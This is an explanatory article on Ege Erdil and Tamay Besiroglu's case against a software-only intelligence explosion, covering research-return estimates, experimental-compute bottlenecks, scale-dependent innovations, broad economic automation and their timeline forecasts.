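# Erdil and Besiroglu's case against a software-only intelligence explosion

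## The feedback loop and the two researchers who doubt it

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress speeds itself up through better software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at the research organisation Epoch AI before founding the company Mechanize, are two of the best-known critics of the idea, which they usually call the "software-only singularity". Both expect AI to remake the economy eventually, but they doubt that AI systems doing AI research could bring this about on their own, since research also needs computing power, experiments and data.

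The "software-only" part matters because chip factories take years to build. An explosion that had to wait for new chips would give people some warning, but one that ran on existing chips might give very little. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an analysis from a research group that takes the possibility seriously, gives two reasons for concern. The first is that dangerous abilities might arrive before safeguards are ready. The second is that most proposals for regulating AI work through hardware, for instance by requiring a safety test once a training run passes some threshold of computing power, and fast software progress would soon make such thresholds out of date.

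Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers at once. Like human researchers, they propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Some of the ideas work and raise software efficiency, so the same computing power yields more AI capability. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run 20,000 researchers, or a smaller number of smarter ones. The larger workforce finds the next doubling sooner, and the cycle repeats. Forethought counts nearly everything except the raw hardware as software, including the design of the neural network, the training method, data gathering and "scaffolding", the code around a model that lets it use tools or act as an agent.

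Erdil describes the loop in much the same way. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, he assumed a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data, not counting data that AI systems generate themselves. Better AIs would use that computing power more efficiently to do AI research, and the process would continue "for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out", producing something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil's earlier *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) set a stricter test, requiring algorithmic progress to run ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubles.

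Software efficiency has been rising quickly for years. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computing power a later system needs to reach the same level of performance. Forethought gathered several such estimates. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a set standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models from 2012 to 2023, Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of about eight months, with a 95% interval from five to fourteen. Forethought settled on roughly six months, partly because Epoch's figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

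These figures are less reliable than they look. They measure how little compute a system needs to do an old task, and mostly miss new abilities, such as the change that turned a text predictor into ChatGPT. Erdil, who worked on several of the projects that produced such estimates, thinks the field has a poor understanding of software efficiency as a concept.

### The growth equation

A growing number of human researchers produced most of that progress. Replacing them with AI systems creates the loop, but the loop does not have to accelerate. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency may take more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

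Economists have a standard equation for this contest, which Charles Jones used in the 1990s to describe how research raises productivity. Applied to AI software, and leaving out a constant that only sets the unit of time, it reads:

growth rate of A = L^λ · A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, and L is research effort, the thinking that people or AI systems put into research. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises.

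If L stays constant, growth slows as A rises, because A^(−β) shrinks. But in the loop, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The usual measure of this is the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, while at exactly 1 efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate.

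If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r is 2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take just under 20 months. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20.5 months, which is why people speak of a "singularity". No real process could do that, partly because training a new model can take months. Forethought lists this training time as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion.

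If β is 1.5 and everything else stays the same, r is two-thirds and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The first four take 6, 8.5, 12 and 17 months, and the same thousandfold improvement takes 37 years. Software never stops improving, and AI systems still do all the research, but progress is too slow to be called an explosion.

So a great deal depends on r, and the natural way to estimate it is from history. If efficiency doubled twice a year over a long period while research effort doubled once a year, r would be about 2. Forethought makes this kind of comparison, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort, and finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

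A problem with reading history this way is that the researchers of those years also had more and more computing power. Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that the computing power used for the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. If researchers are the only input in the equation, all the progress is attributed to them, including whatever came from bigger experiments. In a software-only explosion, the number of researchers would grow while the number of chips stayed fixed.

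### Experimental compute as a second input

A research idea is worth little until somebody tests it, and in AI a test means running code on chips. Experimental compute, or K, is the computing power used to test research ideas, as distinct from training or serving finished models. Economists have a stock formula for combining two inputs of this kind:

effective research input = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

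This quantity replaces L in the growth equation. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, reflects how much experimental compute matters relative to thinking. The parameter ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma) = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output.

The differences become very large once L far exceeds K. The table shows the factor by which effective research input grows as research effort multiplies, with K fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

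| Research effort grows | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000,000 times | just under 2 times | 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |

If K is truly fixed and σ is below 1, the effective research input has a ceiling. An astronomy department with a single telescope can hire more astronomers, who will choose targets better and get more from each night's data, but past some point another astronomer adds almost nothing. At σ = 0.5, multiplying research effort by a million does not quite double the effective input. Once the input is near its ceiling, the growth equation behaves as if L were constant, so growth slows however high r is, and every feedback loop eventually fades.

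However, if σ is 0.91 instead of 0.5, again with equal weights, the ceiling is about 1,100 times the starting level, and a loop with a high r could accelerate for a long time before reaching it. Showing that σ is below 1 therefore doesn't by itself rule out an explosion that matters unless σ is far enough below 1.

When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α). More research effort always helps and there is no ceiling, but doubling it raises effective input by less than double. The loop now accelerates only if r times (1−α) is above 1. With equal weights, r has to exceed 2. The earlier example with r = 2, which went through ten doublings in under 20 months, now doubles at a constant rate of once every six months.

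If σ is above 1, thinking can substitute for experiments. AI researchers might work out from theory or old experimental results what they would otherwise have had to test. When L is large enough, the effective input grows almost in proportion to L, so the original condition applies again and the loop accelerates if r is above 1.

The formula counts computing power as K but leaves open whether better software could let the same chips run more experiments. If it could, the useful amount of K would rise along with A, and so would the ceiling. Forethought relies on this possibility when it argues that a fixed stock of chips need not stop an explosion. The formula also omits data, which Erdil treats as a further input that research effort can't produce. He expects that if research effort grew by many orders of magnitude while compute and data stayed mostly the same, these inputs would probably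 become bottlenecks and the loop would fizzle out. His view corresponds to the left-hand column of the table, or something near it.

### Erdil and Besiroglu

Both men came to this question from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the computing power, data and algorithms behind AI systems. Besiroglu co-founded it, and Erdil was a researcher there. In April 2025 they launched Mechanize with Matthew Barnett, another Epoch researcher. The company had about 35 people by the summer of 2026, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026).

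Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, tests and grading systems that AI developers can use to train agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) quotes the company's website, which gives its long-term goal as "the full automation of valuable work across the economy" and its current focus as software engineering. The business fits the founders' outlook fairly well, because if AI can take over ordinary jobs only after a lot of work on realistic training tasks, somebody has to make those tasks. It also gives them a commercial interest in that outlook. Patel's podcast has run two long interviews with Erdil, one of which included Besiroglu. Patel is an investor in Mechanize and disclosed this in the 2025 episode.

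In August 2026 Google was negotiating to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, in a deal reportedly worth about $1.5 billion. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report of 12 September that relays *Business Insider*, says Google completed the hire. It repeats the $1.5 billion figure from the talks but gives no final price. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, from August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved as well. Mechanize was to carry on under another chief executive. Erdil is now at DeepMind too; Patel introduced him as a researcher there in November.

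Erdil and Besiroglu expect a lot from AI, unlike ordinary AI sceptics, who think the technology is overhyped. They founded a company to automate all work, and they expect AI to match people at nearly all of it eventually, though later than many of their colleagues do. They also think economic growth may become explosive, meaning many times faster than today's. Erdil has spoken of perhaps a tenfold acceleration.

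Besiroglu objects to the phrase "intelligence explosion". He told Patel that it is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase enormously, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed in the same period, and people moved into cities. An account of only the steam engines would miss most of what happened. Similarly, he expects very smart AI systems to be one change among many.

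Erdil's disagreement with the software-only story is largely about what has to happen first. In that story, AI systems automate AI research early, progress accelerates inside the laboratories, and the rest of the economy follows. Erdil expects AI to automate much of the economy before any great acceleration begins. A fast-growing world economy could then supply the chips and data that rapid AI progress needs, which simulated researchers in a single data centre could not supply themselves. He considers this broader kind of singularity "quite plausible".

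He also does not rule out the narrower, software-only kind. In 2025 he called his own arguments against it "not very strong" and gave it about a 10% chance over the following decade. In November 2026 he told Patel the chance was perhaps 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

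## Why they expect the loop to stall

Erdil and Besiroglu have four main reasons for doubting a software-only intelligence explosion. They argue that software improvements get harder to find, that research needs experiments as well as thinking, and that many of the most valuable improvements help only in very large training runs. Their fourth reason, that a researcher's job involves much more than reasoning and writing code, concerns when the loop could start rather than how long it would last.

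### Diminishing returns

If thinking were the only input to research, whether the loop stalls would depend only on whether r is above 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software and for the whole US economy.

Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers record how many rating points each new version gains, and Erdil and Besiroglu convert those points into software efficiency using a known relationship between rating and computing time. They measure research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. The Stockfish data gave 255 usable readings of efficiency, enough to fit the growth equation with random noise and sudden jumps added. The largest jump came in 2020, when Stockfish began evaluating positions with a small neural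 network. The best-fit value of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. That is a little below the threshold of 1, but the data are also consistent with a value above it.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second is a cruder method, and gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. It works well when both quantities grow at steady exponential rates, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Forethought's historical comparison of software progress with the number of researchers uses the same kind of division, so it deserves the same caution.

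For each of the other four kinds of software, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people publishing on it. They started with a 90% interval for r of about 0.03 to 37.5 and narrowed it using the single data point for each field.

| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
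| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 90% interval 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 90% interval 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 90% interval 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 90% interval 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| US economy | 1948–2014 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 0.27 |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its successes. SAT solvers work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1.

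None of these fields is a perfect stand-in for AI research. The loop depends on how much compute a company needs to run its AI researchers, whereas the computer-vision figure measures the compute needed for training and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. Researchers may also move into fields that already look promising, which would distort the estimated effect of adding researchers. The Stockfish estimate uses tests as its input. Tests are experiments, so the estimate describes what happened when ideas and experiments grew together, which could not happen in a software-only explosion.

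In the US economy, researcher numbers and productivity rose so smoothly together that 66 yearly observations provide about as much information as three for telling λ and β apart. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The standard error in the table assumes that the effect is positive.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a plain-language summary of the paper, gives the Stockfish result the most weight because it has the best data. The summary still calls it "very plausible" that r is above 1 for software. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett conclude that a software-only explosion would be "about as likely as not" if research effort were the only input.

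Erdil used the same even odds for his 10% estimate in 2025. He thought an explosion was about as likely as not if his other arguments failed, so the estimate implies roughly a one-in-five chance that they fail. Diminishing returns therefore explain only part of his scepticism, and the rest must come from the other arguments, the most important of which is about experimental compute.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

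Erdil and Besiroglu think that experiments and research effort are complements. In Erdil's analogy, experiments are an army's soldiers and research effort is its leadership, and 100 soldiers won't get very far however good their generals are.

As part of the evidence, Erdil and Barnett point out that AI has had the fastest growth in both experimental compute and software efficiency of any software field they know about. Each has been rising about three- to fourfold a year. Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that traditional software improves by about 30% a year, roughly in line with computer hardware. AI followed the same pattern until the deep-learning era, when software progress and the growth of computing power sped up together.

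Besiroglu also observed that new algorithms and architectures tend to come from labs with many chips rather than from universities or small institutes. Several of the best-known discoveries were ways of using hardware better. The transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, let developers do more of the computation in parallel. FlashAttention made one of the transformer's central operations more efficient on chips, and the Chinchilla scaling law showed how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data.

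Patel was not convinced that the coincidence showed cause and effect. He said OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less computing power because its effort was more focused. Erdil replied that either input can be the bottleneck. A badly run laboratory can waste its chips, so a better team with fewer chips may beat it, but we can't infer from this how far the better team could go if its supply of chips stopped growing.

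Erdil's reply is sound, but the positive case also has a gap, because chips could matter a great deal to research without being hard to replace. If σ were exactly 1, more computing power would still speed up progress, and laboratories with more of it would still make more discoveries. The matching growth rates, the concentration of discoveries and the inventions designed with hardware in mind are good evidence that experiments matter, but they do little to show whether σ is below 1. Erdil and Barnett accept that the growth rates alone can't show how strong the complementarity is.

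They take their figure from US manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital was 0.7. According to Erdil and Barnett, complementarity that strong would make a software-only explosion stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that specialised code libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already automated large parts of research, yet the benefits have been modest. This is what one would expect if the remaining tasks limit overall progress. They admit, however, that this evidence concerns the different tasks within research and does not directly measure the balance between research effort and experiments.

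### What σ = 0.7 would mean

For example, suppose the formula for effective research input has σ = 0.7 and equal weights on effort and experiments (α = 0.5), and experimental compute is fixed. Thirty times as much research effort then speeds up research only about threefold, and even unlimited effort only about fivefold.

The table applies the growth equation to this case, with λ = 1 and β = 0.4. These values give r = 2.5, higher than the central estimate for any field above except SAT solvers. Since the chips are fixed, research effort grows at the same rate as software efficiency. All figures are multiples of their starting values.

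| Software efficiency (A) | Effective research input | Growth rate of A | Growth rate if thinking were the only input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 0.79 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 16 |

At the start, an extra 1% of research effort raises the effective input by 0.5%, while an extra 1% of software efficiency slows further progress by 0.4%, so growth speeds up slightly. But as effort grows faster than experiments, each further 1% of effort adds less. The two effects cancel out once efficiency has risen about 2.6-fold, and growth peaks at only 5% above its starting rate. It falls back to that rate once efficiency has risen about sevenfold, and then keeps falling.

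This agrees with Erdil and Barnett's claim that the loop would stall within an order of magnitude of improvement, and their conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value of r. With the computer-vision estimate of 1.44, growth would slow from the start. With the SAT-solver estimate of 3.54, growth would peak about 26% above its starting rate, after a ninefold improvement.

The result depends much more on the weights. If experiments had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, unlimited effort could speed up research about 43-fold. With r still at 2.5, growth would peak at about 2.4 times its starting rate, after efficiency had improved 65-fold. That would be a substantial acceleration even with σ still at 0.7. Erdil and Barnett do not give a weight, and one for AI research can't be derived from the manufacturing figure.

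There is also no strong reason to think AI laboratories resemble factories in this respect. Erdil and Barnett offer the figure as one example of how common complementarity is elsewhere in the economy, and they know of no good estimate for AI. They call their evidence low-quality and accept that σ for AI research might be 1 or higher. They conclude that an explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

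Better evidence is hard to get because laboratories usually buy chips and hire researchers at the same time, to avoid wasting money on lopsided growth. Besiroglu told Patel that the available data are "really quite poor". He said he would like to see results from the laboratories that give their training teams different amounts of computing power, but he doubted that even these would settle much. The explosion scenario involves a far greater imbalance than any company would choose.

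Patel raised a possible objection, citing Daniel Kokotajlo's survey of AI researchers. Asked how much they would achieve with a thirtieth of their computing power, they said about a third as much as usual. With σ = 0.7 and equal weights, the formula predicts about a tenth, so the survey, taken at face value, suggests a weaker bottleneck than the one in the illustration. Erdil replied that a researcher with less computing power would still benefit from discoveries by colleagues and competitors with plenty of chips, and nobody has seen what would happen if the whole industry had only a thirtieth of its computing power. Besiroglu added that researchers tend to overstate the role of clever ideas, sometimes attaching an elegant equation from physics to a result after the fact to impress reviewers.

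### Improvements that need scale

Estimates of software efficiency usually assume that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor for every system, large or small. Erdil thinks most of the important improvements are instead scale-dependent innovations, which work only in large training runs. He also thinks they take a lot of experimental compute to discover.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho noted in 2024 that some software improvements save far more computing power in large applications than in small ones. Sorting a list is a simple example. A basic method needs about n² steps for a list of n items, and a better one needs about n log₂ n. The better method cuts the number of steps by a factor of three for ten items and by a factor of about 50,000 for a million. A programmer who sorted only short lists would have little reason to care about it, and measured progress in sorting would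 depend heavily on how long people's lists had become.

AI developers have been increasing the size of their training runs for more than a decade. If many software improvements are worthwhile only in larger runs, then some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software depended on that growth. Once computing power stopped growing, developers would lose this source of new improvements. Past rates of software progress would then be a poor guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips, even with unlimited research effort.

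The problem would be especially serious for a large population of AI researchers sharing a small experimental budget. They could run many small tests, but the results might lead them to reject an idea that would have worked at full size. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also treats this problem as serious. It cites the transformer and mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each piece of text, as breakthroughs whose benefits appear only at large scale.

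Still, Erdil gives no measurement of how much past progress was of this kind. The argument also has little bearing on the early part of an explosion, because today's training runs are already enormous and there may be plenty of improvements left to find that work well at their present size. The number left matters a great deal, since a few quick doublings of efficiency could be important even if the process then stalled.

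### The researcher's job

All of this assumes that AI systems have taken over research. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI's current skill at coding and mathematics doesn't mean this will happen early, because researchers' daily work involves more than these skills.

Erdil and Besiroglu took the list of tasks for medical scientists from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and asked which ones a system could do with abstract reasoning alone. They counted any purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work as abstract reasoning, including coding and writing reports. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks qualified, including writing journal articles and applying for grants. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

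Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need physical presence. Again, much of the work required physical handling or the ability to carry out long, complicated projects. They infer that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's work, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

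The exercise supports this better for medicine than for AI. AI researchers do nearly all of their work on a computer, so they don't have the physical tasks that make a medical scientist hard to replace. The remaining difficulties are managing long projects, working with other people and deciding what to do when a plan fails. The labels are also rough judgements, and some are debatable. For instance, Erdil and Barnett put planning and directing studies of disease outside abstract reasoning, although much of that work could be done at a desk.

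Erdil discussed these remaining skills with Barnett on an Epoch AI podcast. He said AI systems had gone from being worse than almost any human programmer to being among the best at competitive programming, but had improved far more slowly at acting sensibly over a long period. His example was Anthropic's model Claude, which could explain how to get through a cave in an old *Pokémon* game but got stuck there for days when playing it. He also thought that automating mathematics alone would do little for technology in general, because mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of other bottlenecks.

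Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar argument about programmers in *How to fully automate software engineering*, where they distinguish writing code from doing the whole job. Compilers already produce nearly all the machine code that computers run, and ready-made libraries have replaced much of what a web developer wrote by hand in 2000, yet the number of software engineers has grown. They expected that AI would soon write the vast majority of code and that engineers would spend more time planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. Software engineering might therefore be one of the last white-collar jobs to be fully automated, even though coding might be among the first white-collar tasks that AI takes over.

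They trace the difficulty to a lack of suitable training material. AI developers can easily reward a model when its code passes tests, but it is much harder to grade whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether the model understood a customer who didn't quite know what they wanted. The simulated workplaces of 2025 were also crude. Most could not support several AI agents working together, and one standard connection to the messaging program Slack lacked a search function. Mechanize sells products meant to fill these gaps.

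Companies can work to fix a shortage of good training environments, so this argument may weaken sooner than the one about experimental compute. In 2025 Besiroglu told Patel that he would change his views substantially if an AI could finish an unfamiliar, newly released video game from the online store Steam. By November 2026, according to Patel, Erdil expected AI systems to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027.

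## Broad automation, long timelines and a slower takeoff

In Epoch AI's article on broad automation, Erdil and Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value may come from routine jobs if AI can take over a researcher's whole job only after it can do many jobs that are more routine. They were responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all named scientific research among AI's main benefits.

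Erdil and Besiroglu think a technology that could automate all research and development (R&D) and do nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they think the same technology would be worth more if companies used it for ordinary work.

### What R&D is worth

From 1988 to 2022, labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Some of this came from a rise of about 0.8% a year in total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 percentage points a year to R&D funded by private companies.

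Public money pays for about a quarter of R&D, but its benefits may spread further than those of private R&D. Erdil and Barnett use a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that publicly funded R&D accounts for a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 percentage points. This brings the contribution of all R&D to 0.4 points, about a fifth of labour productivity growth. About half of labour productivity growth came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Better management, practical experience and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

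Actual spending fits these shares fairly well. The US invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and capital contributes about five times as much to productivity growth as private R&D does.

Erdil and Barnett compare R&D with labour using the elasticity of output, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. It is about 0.6 for labour in the US, and they think it is around a fifth of that for R&D. If these values hold for large changes, doubling labour raises output by 52%, while doubling R&D raises it by about 9%. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so AI has far more paid work to take over outside research.

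However, because the research workforce is small, a given number of AI workers would also enlarge it by a much greater proportion than it would the whole workforce. If the first AI workers added the equivalent of 5% of today's labour and were spread across the economy, they would raise output by about 3%. If they all went into R&D instead, they would roughly double the labour in it, and output might eventually rise by as much as 9%, or less if laboratories lacked the equipment to match. So on Erdil and Barnett's figures, the first AI workers could be more useful in research, even though automating everything else is worth more in total.

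Companies might still use AI systems for work other than research. Most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that paid for it, and Erdil and Barnett expect this to weaken the incentive to use AI for research. The effect seems weaker for AI laboratories, which are competing to build the best model, and for governments, which may value military and cyber research for reasons that have little to do with GDP.

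Barnett shared the article on an online forum in April 2025, and readers there and elsewhere questioned whether the past is a good guide. Human researchers take decades to train, can keep only a few things in mind at once and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. R&D might contribute far more if research effort grew a thousandfold and these limits disappeared. Economists may also underestimate R&D because its benefits spill over to other companies and are hard to trace.

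Erdil and Barnett had anticipated the point about spillovers. They doubt that R&D explains most growth in total factor productivity, since productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons. They add that even if R&D explained all of this growth, as Bloom and colleagues assumed in an influential 2020 paper, the elasticity for R&D would be about 0.3, still only half that of labour.

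This answer is good on spillovers but weaker on the thousandfold increase. At an elasticity of 0.3, a thousand times as much R&D would multiply output by about eight, which would be transformative by itself. Nobody knows whether an elasticity estimated from ordinary growth would hold over such a large increase.

Another complaint was that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to GDP. Barnett replied that the claim was about economic output. He added that new technology depends on much besides formal R&D, including the infrastructure and labour needed to run experiments and use the results.

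### A takeoff across the economy

Erdil and Barnett expect takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative, to begin with AI systems gradually becoming able to do a wider range of tasks. Growth in computing power would drive most of the improvement. Companies would use the systems for more kinds of work, increasing output, and invest part of the proceeds in chips, data centres and other capital, which would support more AI workers.

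In today's economy, a shortage of people limits this cycle. A company can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture workers to use them, so each extra machine adds less. If AI systems could do nearly every job, companies could build labour as well as capital. Doubling both would roughly double output even without new technology, and any gain in productivity would raise output further. Growth would then accelerate, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more.

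The acceleration therefore comes late. Until AI has automated much of the economy, it will be better than people at some of the tasks a job requires and worse at others.

The economists Jones and Tonetti give this picture some support, but also a reason to expect less from it. They find that capital's productivity at individual tasks in the US has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In their model of the future, which automates the production of both goods and ideas, growth accelerates, but "remarkably" slowly, because of "weak links", tasks that limit total output because doing more of other tasks can't make up for them.

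Erdil and Besiroglu cite the same kind of complementarity in arguing against the software-only loop. If this complementarity is strong everywhere, a tenfold acceleration of the whole economy may also be a long way off.

Erdil and Barnett expect a "diffuse and salient" takeoff. It would affect a large share of occupations, and most people would notice it, because several waves of automation would displace workers before growth became explosive. They contrast this with Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" doing research. They also think plans shouldn't assume that public opinion will stay as it is today, because it would change a great deal as people lost their jobs. Society would have much more warning than in a software-only explosion, though it might still respond badly.

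### The predicted order and the events of 2026

Erdil and Barnett predicted that ordinary jobs would be automated first, but this does not mean they expected AI to be slow at mathematics. Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that an important part of their thinking was Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

His explanation was that evolution has had little time to make humans good at skills such as advanced language, which they developed perhaps 100,000 years ago, and chess, which is much more recent. It has had far longer to work on movement and perception. Erdil added that animals already have many of the abilities a good worker needs, including the pursuit of long-term goals. On this view, abstract reasoning should be among the first things AI masters, and success at it should be weak evidence that AI can do the rest of a job.

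In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, while businesses' adoption of AI remained partial. This is roughly what one would expect from Moravec's paradox. Still, AI went further in mathematics than Erdil and Besiroglu's comments in 2025 suggested. Erdil said that reasoning models were usually not creative, and that he had never seen one produce a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. Besiroglu thought they were good at neatly separated problems but poor at finding new ways of thinking. They were describing the models of the time, and solving a problem isn't the same as inventing a concept, but routine methods seldom solve problems that mathematicians have been stuck on for decades.

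The partial adoption is harder to interpret, because neither the widespread job automation that Erdil and Barnett expected to come first nor the full automation of R&D has happened yet. They could still be right about the order, but they would be wrong if laboratories automated all of their own research while people still did most other office work.

AI research could be automated before other work even if both required similar abilities. AI researchers are expensive, so a laboratory has a strong reason to replace them even with costly AI systems. Research can succeed despite many failed attempts, and it is less regulated than medicine or law. The laboratories also know the work well and have records of it to train on. Erdil and Barnett mostly argue about which abilities AI needs for a job, and they do much less to show how quickly different employers will adopt AI.

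### From revenue to a date

Erdil doesn't expect a software-only explosion to shorten the process, so he looks for a trend in AI's effect on the economy that he can extend. In his April 2025 essay on timelines, he chose the revenue of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. NVIDIA publishes results every quarter, and its customers include large technology companies as well as AI laboratories.

He then estimated the revenue that would correspond to fully automating remote work, when AI can do all jobs that can be done from a computer. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which gives about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is around a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

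If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its long-run exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 growth had been closer to linear, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. Extending that trend would put full automation centuries away, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic.

He preferred a curve between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, rising from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom boom ended, and revenue adjusted for inflation has doubled at most twice since 2000.

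The table shows how much the assumed slowdown matters. It starts from revenue of $100 billion, roughly what the world spent on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024, which doubles every year at first. The calculation is simplified, so the dates won't match Erdil's curves exactly.

| Fall in growth rate after each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 34 |
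| 50% (close to a straight line) | more than 200 |

In this calculation, a 10% fall adds only about three years, although Erdil wrote that any allowance for a slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. His median of about 20 years corresponds to a fall of slightly more than 20%. He gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance because he thought revenue growth might not slow.

The $20 trillion threshold also assumes that AI labour will cost about as much as the wages it replaces. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, $2 trillion would be enough. Revenue would reach that level in about nine years even if growth fell by 30% after each doubling.

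Erdil thought AI labour wouldn't be so cheap at first. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but only about a thousand times faster at translation. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, was less than ten times faster than a person. He expected this speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI moved on to longer and messier tasks. He also estimated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100 (then a standard AI chip) or equivalent. That was close to the world's average economic output per person, and revenue per chip had not grown since the release of ChatGPT, even though models had become much better.

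He also arrived at 20 years by estimating computing power. He assumed that AI systems would at first need at least as much of it as the brains of the people they replaced. At 10^15 operations a second for each brain, the total for all of humanity is a little under 10^25. NVIDIA's data-centre chips had a combined capacity of only about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, equivalent to four million brains. If chips continued to become cheaper at the usual rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, capacity would reach about 10^26 in 20 years.

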